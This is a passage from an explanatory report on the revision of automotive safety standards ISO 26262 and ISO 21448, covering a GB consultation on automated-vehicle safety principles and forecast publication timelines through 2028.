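Great Britain is still working on its rules, and in 2026 the government was consulting on draft safety principles for automated vehicles. The industry association ITS UK supported the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

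### The next editions of both standards

ISO is revising both standards, and the drafts keep them separate. ISO lists the third edition of ISO 26262 Part 7, which covers production, operation and service, as a working draft whose comment period has closed. The draft's summary still excludes nominal performance from the standard's scope. It also exempts systems already in development when the new edition appears, so the 2018 edition will probably remain in use for years.

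ISO's page gives no publication date. In its *Automotive Standards Update*, the consultancy Omnex expects a second draft in late 2026, a draft international standard in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Bley and Conrad call the edition ISO 26262:2027 in *Functional Safety vs. SOTIF*, but 2027 now looks too early for a text that is still a working draft.

ISO 26262 may become less strict about excluding nominal performance. Bley and Conrad report that a working group is exploring how to bring elements of safe nominal performance into functional safety. Omnex lists gaps that the ISO 26262 committees should address, including machine-learning validation, scenario coverage and handover to the driver. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 already deal with much of this, so filling the gaps in ISO 26262 could increase the overlap between the standards.

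The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO began studying a working draft on July 3, 2026 (ISO, 2026). The draft has the same scope as the 2022 edition and still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. Omnex doesn't expect a draft international standard until the last quarter of 2028. On that timetable, companies would have to combine a 2028 edition of ISO 26262 with the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. In the EU, assessors would still have to be competent in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the withdrawn 2019 specification unless the Commission updates its regulation.
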